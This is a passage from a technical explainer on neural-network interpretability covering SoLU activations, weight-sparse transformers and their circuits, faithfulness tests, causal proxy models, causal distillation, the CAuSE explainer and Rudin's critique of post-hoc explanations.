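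The claim that interpretability reduces capability by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale rests on smaller models that Guide Labs trained with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The fits leave considerable uncertainty. For diffusion models with concepts, the estimated lower limit of the loss has a 90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47.

Madsen and colleagues compare the full-size model, Steerling-8B, with other organisations' models, which also differ in data and training. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) but behind LLaMA 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). They describe this as within roughly 10% of the average for such models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap is larger after instruction training, when Steerling-8B scores 33.6% and LLaMA 3 scores 55.4% on a different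 set of six benchmarks. Most of the other models date from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how much the design would lower the performance of a current frontier model. Guide Labs itself produced Steerling-8B's benchmark scores, the scaling results and all the measurements of interpretability and steering.

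## Networks made simpler without a target model

People choose the variables of a concept bottleneck before they train it. Other researchers change the architecture or the training procedure so that whatever the network learns is easier to work out afterwards, without choosing the variables or the algorithm themselves. Calling such a network "more interpretable" means that an explanation takes less effort to find, not that the network realises a particular causal model.

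Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, stated this aim openly in *Softmax Linear Units*. They compared themselves to people who reverse engineer a program and also design the computer it runs on. They regard understanding any network as a major undertaking, so they aimed to make the work more manageable, not to produce a network that anyone could understand straight away.

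### Neurons that compete

According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks spread each feature over many neurons because this lets them represent more features than they have neurons, at the price of some interference. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, discourages this by making the neurons in a feed-forward layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

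The fractions for all the neurons add up to 1, and the largest inputs get most of the total. If one neuron has the input 4 and three have 0, the first outputs about 3.8. If all four have the input 1, each outputs 0.25. A feature therefore keeps more of its strength on one neuron than spread over several.

Models that used SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this loss in performance by adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size.

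They then judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on the text that activated each neuron most, and counted the neuron as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of readable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could be chance.

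Elhage and colleagues worried that the normalisation had restored superposition along with performance. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, so the feature is hard to notice in the activations before normalisation. Normalisation then enlarges the whole pattern again, and later layers can still use it. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words, though this check was informal and not blinded. If the suspicion is right, SoLU made some features easier to see and others harder, and the readable neurons could lead researchers to think wrongly that they understood the whole layer.

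In a note added after publication, they also became more pessimistic about the measure itself. A neuron's strongest activations may follow a simple rule even if its weaker ones don't, especially in networks designed to make the strongest ones look simple.

### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted a network's connections instead, training small transformers on Python code with most of the weights held at zero. Each neuron in an ordinary, dense transformer reads from all the channels (the numbers the network keeps for a token), but a neuron in a weight-sparse transformer reads from only a few. Spreading a concept over many channels therefore uses up scarce connections.

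After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense network and usually reaches the final sparsity halfway through. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder rule for activations leaves about one in four nonzero.

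The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A node in a circuit is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a channel that a layer reads or writes. Every node has a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 if it doesn't:

$$x_i' = m_i\,x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad \text{minimise}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(m) + k \sum_i m_i.$$

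Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar{x}_i$ is its average over the general training data, so a removed node is fixed at its average. The constant $k$ sets the penalty for keeping a node. A loss of 0.15, the usual target, corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

A circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights, or edges, that connect its nodes. For comparison, the researchers pruned a dense model with the same loss on general code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights performed better and had smaller circuits. Making a model sparser without changing its size also shrank its circuits, but made it less capable.

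A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an equally capable dense one, for both training and use. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's non-zero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier, and they have not yet scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple.

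### Closing a quotation mark

In one task, a string in the code opens with a single or a double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The published circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer read each token. One is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
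2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to decide where to look and the second to decide what to copy.
3. At the end of the string, the head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position.
4. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

Let $k_t$ be the head's score for token $t$, and $v_t$ the signal for the type of mark. The head copies

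$$\sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{k_t}}{\sum_s e^{k_s}}.$$

If the score were 5 for the opening mark and 0 for nine other tokens, the opening mark would get 94% ($148/157$) of the attention, so the other tokens would hardly affect the result.

The circuit still does the task when every other node is frozen at its average value, but the network does badly when the circuit's nodes are frozen instead. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them, so the explanation leaves out most of these parts' connections. It would leave out far more in a dense network.

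A second circuit gives better evidence, because its explanation predicted mistakes. The circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than one open bracket averages over 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model, with nothing removed, did. The researchers could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list.

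The researchers explained only three circuits by hand. They had chosen these for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated a more modest task. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, then switched it off only where the rule applied. A good rule restores most of the lost performance in the first case and little in the second.

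On new text, the rules reliably passed for 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in another. The figure was 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as the second sparse model, and 0.4% for a small Pythia model. Sparsity helps, but most non-zero weights still have no rule that reliably passes. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. One neuron that responds to numbers had nine non-zero input weights, and the rules for several of them differed in how many digits the number had.

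### An easier search is still a search

Interchange intervention training fits the network $L$ to a given target model $H$, usually under a given alignment $\Pi$. Sparse training and SoLU also change $L$, but specify neither $H$ nor $\Pi$. Researchers have to find both after training, with the weights fixed, as in any post-hoc explanation. They found the algorithm for quotation marks this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes sparse training as a complement to post-hoc analysis of dense networks, and says that large parts of the sparse models remain unexplained.

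Unlike training towards a target model, this approach lets researchers find algorithms they hadn't thought of. But it doesn't guarantee that what they find is right, and a small circuit is easy to believe. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, with weaker results on the third. The circuits looked readable, but several checks suggested that pruning had partly created them.

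For example, Drori looked for circuits that continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This task is nonsensical, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes, and this difference is too small to be reassuring. In some circuits, a node also had a different role than in the full model. One node was active on male names before pruning and on female names after it.

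In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can complete these correctly by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name, or the one that doesn't match the second. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong word, so they misrepresented how the model does the task even though they gave the right answers on the sentences used for pruning.

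Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but he does not reject sparse training. His version also differed from OpenAI's in setting removed nodes to zero. This usually gave smaller circuits, but he thinks freezing the nodes at their averages may have been more faithful. Normalisation is a problem here, as it was with SoLU. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and the last normalisation enlarges whatever is left, so a few nodes can produce an effect that required many in the full model. When Drori prevented this enlargement, circuits grew much larger.

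### Testing whether the circuit is realised

Interchange interventions on the full network can test whether it realises the quotation-mark algorithm. The target model would have a variable for the type of opening mark, aligned with the second neuron at the opening mark's token. If a researcher copies this neuron's activation from a string that opens with a single quotation mark into a string that opens with a double one, the network should close the second string with a single mark. Gao and colleagues used similar swaps to check their descriptions of individual nodes.

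The parts outside the circuit should also be tested. Causal scrubbing would replace their activations with those they produce on unrelated code. Freezing them at their average activations is a weaker test, because it removes all their variation. Gao and colleagues report that the replacement test was much harder to pass, and that their circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standard. A commenter on Drori's post added that pruning can result in removals whose errors cancel out, and suggested testing the circuit by replacing random or deliberately unfavourable selections of the outside parts.

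The inputs also have to vary enough. One of OpenAI's circuits tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. If the two inputs in each pair use the same variable name, swapping between them cannot reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### From a sparse network to a dense one

Even a correct explanation of a sparse network might not apply to the dense networks that people use. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake with long lists, which suggests a shared mechanism. But this evidence is behavioural, and the 30 networks that tracked whether the number of ones was odd or even behaved identically even though their mechanisms differed in size.

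Gao and colleagues therefore tried to tie a sparse model to a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, simple maps that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and feed-forward layer. One of the losses translates the sparse model's state $h_i^{s}$ at layer $i$ and lets the dense model finish the run:

$$\mathcal{L}_{s \to d} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\Big(y^{d},\ D_{\ge i}\big(g_i(h_i^{s})\big)\Big).$$

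Here $g_i$ is the bridge, $D_{\ge i}$ is the dense model from layer $i$ onwards, $y^{d}$ is its normal prediction, and KL measures how much two predictions differ. A second loss does the same in the opposite direction, and a third compares the translated activations with the real ones.

They then edited a channel in the sparse model that holds the type of quotation mark, changing it from double to single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, and the probability of a colon also rose, but less steeply.

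The bridges thus found directions that influence the dense model's answers, but the dense model may still reach those answers by different steps from the sparse model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises this concern about sparse replacements for parts of a network, and compares it to the many algorithms that sort a list equally well. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a replacement for a toy network with a known circuit turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps with the same behaviour. Bridges at every layer should make such shortcuts harder, because the sparse model has to match the dense one's intermediate states, but they don't rule out different steps within a layer.

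A stronger test would treat the sparse model as the target model and the bridges as the alignment, and measure IIA for many nodes on many new pairs of inputs. The two published experiments are a small start on this. If the test succeeded, people would be justified in using the sparse model to reason about the dense one, but they would still have to understand the sparse model. Gao and colleagues expect its circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, so they suggest training bridged models only on narrow, important kinds of input, such as those involving deception.

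## A second network trained to explain the first

Gao and colleagues built bridges between a sparse network and a dense one so that people could study the sparse one instead. Other researchers keep a network's weights fixed and train a second network solely to explain it. They use the loss from interchange intervention training (IIT), but take the training labels from the original network instead of the target model.

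### What if the service had been bad?

Suppose a network predicts that a restaurant review gives four stars, and someone wants to know how much the praise for the service contributed. The direct test is to rewrite the review so that the service is bad, change nothing else, and run the network on both versions. Usually nobody has written the second version. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a second network, which they call a causal proxy model, to predict the first network's output for the rewritten review without being given that version.

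The data came from CEBaB, a collection that began with 2,299 restaurant reviews. Annotators edited these reviews to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) and tried to keep everything else the same. The edits gave 19,684 training pairs. Where such edits don't exist, researchers can pair a review with another that matches it on every concept except one.

The proxy $P$ starts as a copy of the original network $N$, a classifier that predicts one to five stars. Each concept $C$ gets its own group of neurons $H_C$. In the proxy for BERT, this is a quarter of the 768 numbers that the tenth layer computes for the first token. Let $x$ be a review, $\tilde{x}$ its edited version, and $s$ any training review in which the concept has the new value. The two main losses are

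$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} = \mathrm{Loss}\big(N(x),\ P(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = \mathrm{Loss}\big(N(\tilde{x}),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(P, x, s, H_C)\big).$$

The first trains the proxy to match the original network's answers to ordinary reviews. The second copies $H_C$ from the run on $s$ into the run on $x$, and trains the proxy to match the original network's answer to the edited review. The copied activations are the proxy's only information about the change, so it has to learn to store the concept in $H_C$. It also has to keep the other concepts out of $H_C$, because $s$ may describe different food or a noisier room.

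To explain the original's answer to a new review, a researcher picks a training review with bad service, makes the swap in the proxy and subtracts:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \mathrm{IntInv}(P, x, s, H_C) - N(x).$$

If the original predicts 4 stars and the proxy predicts 2 after the swap, the estimated effect of bad service is −2. If the original gives the edited review 2.5 stars, the measured effect is −1.5 and the estimate is off by half a star.

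Wu and colleagues used the networks' scores for all five ratings instead of a single number of stars. These are the average distances between estimated and measured effects after training on the human edits:

| Original network | Best earlier method | Swap in the original itself | Swap in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
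| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The proxy's errors are much smaller than those of the earlier methods, none of which trained on edited reviews. The researchers also tried a simpler method that did nearly as well. They asked GPT-3 to write the edited review and ran the original network on it. The error was 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM, a recurrent network. On the LSTM, this method beat the proxy. Language models have become much better at such edits since 2022, so the method would probably compare better with the proxy now.

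The quality of the training pairs strongly affects the proxy's error. Instead of using a swap, a second version of the proxy marks the change with a special token added to the review. For BERT, this version's error was 0.45 when it was trained on human edits but 0.63 when it was trained on pairs of separate reviews.

### Using the proxy instead

Wu and colleagues also suggest deploying the proxy in place of the original. They compared the two by F1, a score that combines the share of a network's predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds. For all four networks, the proxy trained on human edits scored within 0.03 of the original. The proxies also explained their own behaviour better than that of the originals. The RoBERTa proxy's estimates had an error of 0.47 when compared with the original's answers to edited reviews, and 0.37 when compared with its own.

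An error of 0.37 is still large for a network used to explain itself. Two possible reasons are that human edits rarely change only one concept and that some information about the concept bypasses $H_C$.

In one example, a review complained about loud music and tasteless decorations but praised the waiters and the pasta. The researchers traced how strongly the words moved the prediction towards or away from a good rating through each group of neurons. In the proxy, the total was −0.98 through the neurons for noise and +1.16 through those for service. In the original, the totals through the same neurons were +0.04 and +0.26. The proxy didn't separate the concepts perfectly, since "delicious" also contributed through the neurons for service.

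### A student and a teacher

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher, so that the student can do the same task with less compute. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2022) added swaps to this procedure in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*. They aligned the layers of a three-layer or six-layer student with those of its teacher, the 12-layer BERT, made matching swaps in both networks, and trained the student to match the teacher's resulting output.

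In the paper's example, both networks fill the gap in "I ate some …" after a swap with "The water … solid". The teacher answers "pizza" and the student "salad", so training moves the student towards "pizza". Adding the swaps to ordinary distillation reduced the six-layer student's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts missing words, from 15.69 to 13.59. It also raised the share of exactly correct answers on a reading test from 70.2% to 72.0%.

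In the formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the teacher is the network $L$ and the student is the high-level model $H$. Training changes $H$ until it abstracts $L$, as in a post-hoc explanation where gradient descent searches for the high-level model. But the student's neurons have no labelled meanings either, so someone who can't understand a 12-layer BERT won't understand a six-layer student much better.

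### Explanations in words

A more recent method produces explanations that anyone can read. *CAuSE*, published in December 2025, trains a language model to explain a classifier that takes both a picture and a text, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. The classifier stays fixed. Its encoder turns the input into a list of numbers $c$, and its last part, $C_1$, turns $c$ into an answer. The explainer works in three steps:

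1. An adapter passes $c$ to GPT-2, which writes a sentence such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes".
2. An aggregator adds up GPT-2's scores for every possible token over the whole sentence and converts the totals into a list as long as $c$.
3. A second classifier $C_2$, built like $C_1$, computes an answer from this list.

The researchers train the explainer with four losses. The first teaches GPT-2 to imitate explanations written by people or, for the memes, by GPT-4o. The second trains $C_2$ to give the same answers as $C_1$, and the third keeps their weights similar. For the fourth, the interchange-intervention loss, the researchers swap the same randomly chosen 20% of neurons in $C_1$ and $C_2$ and penalise any difference between the two networks' outputs. After training, they discard the aggregator and $C_2$ and keep only the part that writes sentences.

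The swaps therefore constrain the written explanation only indirectly. *CAuSE* proves that the explainer abstracts the classifier if $C_2$ is identical to $C_1$ and the steps in between return $c$ unchanged, but it derives this second condition only for an idealised case with two neurons. Even if that condition held, $C_2$ would only repeat what $C_1$ does. The aggregator receives GPT-2's scores for all tokens, including the thousands that GPT-2 doesn't write, so these scores could carry $c$ whatever the sentence says. Adding up the scores also discards the order of the words.

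To measure faithfulness, the researchers change $c$ until the classifier gives a different answer, and check whether the explainer's answer changes with it. They combine this agreement with the share of cases in which the explainer gives a valid answer. Across four classifiers and three data sets, the full method had the best combined score in 10 of 12 combinations, with scores from 25 to 81 out of 100. The results come from a single random seed, and three of the ten wins were by less than 1.5 points.

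The largest gain came from more valid answers. For one meme classifier, GPT-2 trained on explanations alone had a combined score of 18, while the full method scored 53. The share of valid answers rose from 10% to 50%, but agreement among the valid ones fell from 83 to 55. The paper describes two vision-language models that the researchers trained to copy the classifier as worse on every measure. However, on ordinary inputs, these two models reached an F1 of 94 on questions about pictures, while the full method scored between 61 and 88.

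A more basic problem is that the measure checks only the answer, not the reason given for it. For an anti-Semitic meme, the explainer's output was that it was offensive because it promoted stereotypes about Muslims. The answer matches the classifier's, so the measure would count this explanation as faithful. For a picture of a juggler outdoors, the answer was right, but the reason it generated was that several people were standing in front of a building. The researchers attribute such errors to missing detail in $c$ and to context that neither the picture nor the text makes explicit. Some other explanations were ungrammatical or gave no reason.

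In a more promising case, the classifier answered yes when asked whether there was a storm, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". The researchers suggest this shows that the classifier relies on a shortcut, the lack of colour, instead of the clouds. If so, colouring the picture should change the classifier's answer, but they don't report trying this.

### Rudin's objection

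Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to using a separate model to explain a black box. She argues that such an explanation "must be wrong", because if it matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and users can't tell which. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that anyone who wants to use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives should first prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

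Her argument about a perfect match assumes that a faithful explanation has to reproduce everything the original does. Causal abstraction allows explanations that are exact but leave things out. The target model for the four-digit pictures could correctly predict the result of every digit swap and still be unable to read handwriting, so the network would still be needed. The explainer in *CAuSE* can't replace its classifier either, because it needs the classifier's encoder.

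The restaurant proxy is different because it processes the same reviews as the original and gives nearly the same answers. Rudin's conclusion follows here, and the proposal to deploy the proxy amounts to accepting it. But only four groups of neurons in one layer of the proxy have names, and the rest of the network is as opaque as the original, so it isn't the readable model she asks for.

Rudin also points out that an explanation can match a model's predictions while using different features. A model might use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. An explanation that uses race could make almost all the same predictions. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, when it fitted a model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS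 did too.

Interventions answer this part of her objection well. Changing only a person's recorded race changes the explanation's prediction but not the original's, which exposes the error. The proxy's second loss penalises such errors, but only for the four concepts the annotators varied.

They are less help with the explanations that remain wrong. To check the proxy's estimate for a particular review, someone has to edit the review and run the original model on it, which makes the estimate unnecessary. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to idealised scientific models, which are partly false but useful as long as people know where they are false. Users can't learn that about any single review from an average error of 0.45.

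Other defenders, such as Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), argue from results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when it also highlighted the relevant parts of the x-ray. In another experiment it cites, explanations helped people predict how a model's outputs would change with its inputs. The paper also lists studies in which explanations made people rely too much on a system or perform worse with it. So an inexact explanation can be useful, but researchers have to test this for each use. The evaluations of the proxy measured its agreement with a network, and the human raters in *CAuSE* judged only how fluent the explanations were and how well they fitted the answers.

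### Which network has an explanation?

The restaurant proxy learns only from the original's answers to ordinary and edited reviews, and its error is measured against those answers. A good match therefore shows how the original responds when a review describes worse service, but not where the original represents service or whether it represents service separately at all. The version with a special token reserved no neurons for concepts, yet it predicted BERT's responses as well as the version with swaps. When the researchers swapped the same neurons inside the original as a baseline, the errors were larger than the proxy's for all four networks, so the original doesn't seem to keep each concept in those neurons.

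In Gauderis and colleagues' terms, the proxy has behavioural faithfulness to the original, including on edited inputs, but nobody has shown that it has explanatory faithfulness. The named neurons explain part of the proxy, because training put the concepts there. Causal distillation makes matching swaps inside both networks during training, so there is more reason to think its student follows the teacher's internal steps. A proxy with named concepts could be trained in a similar way, but someone would first have to find which of the original's neurons carry each concept.

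Even a fully faithful proxy would describe the network, not the restaurants. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) call an explanation a model of a model. They argue that a faithful explanation of an accurate network still doesn't show that the world works as the network does, because the network may predict well from correlations. If the classifier gives service too much weight, a perfect proxy will too. Oh and Jin would require evidence from outside the two networks, such as an established theory or an experiment in real restaurants, to show how much service matters to diners.
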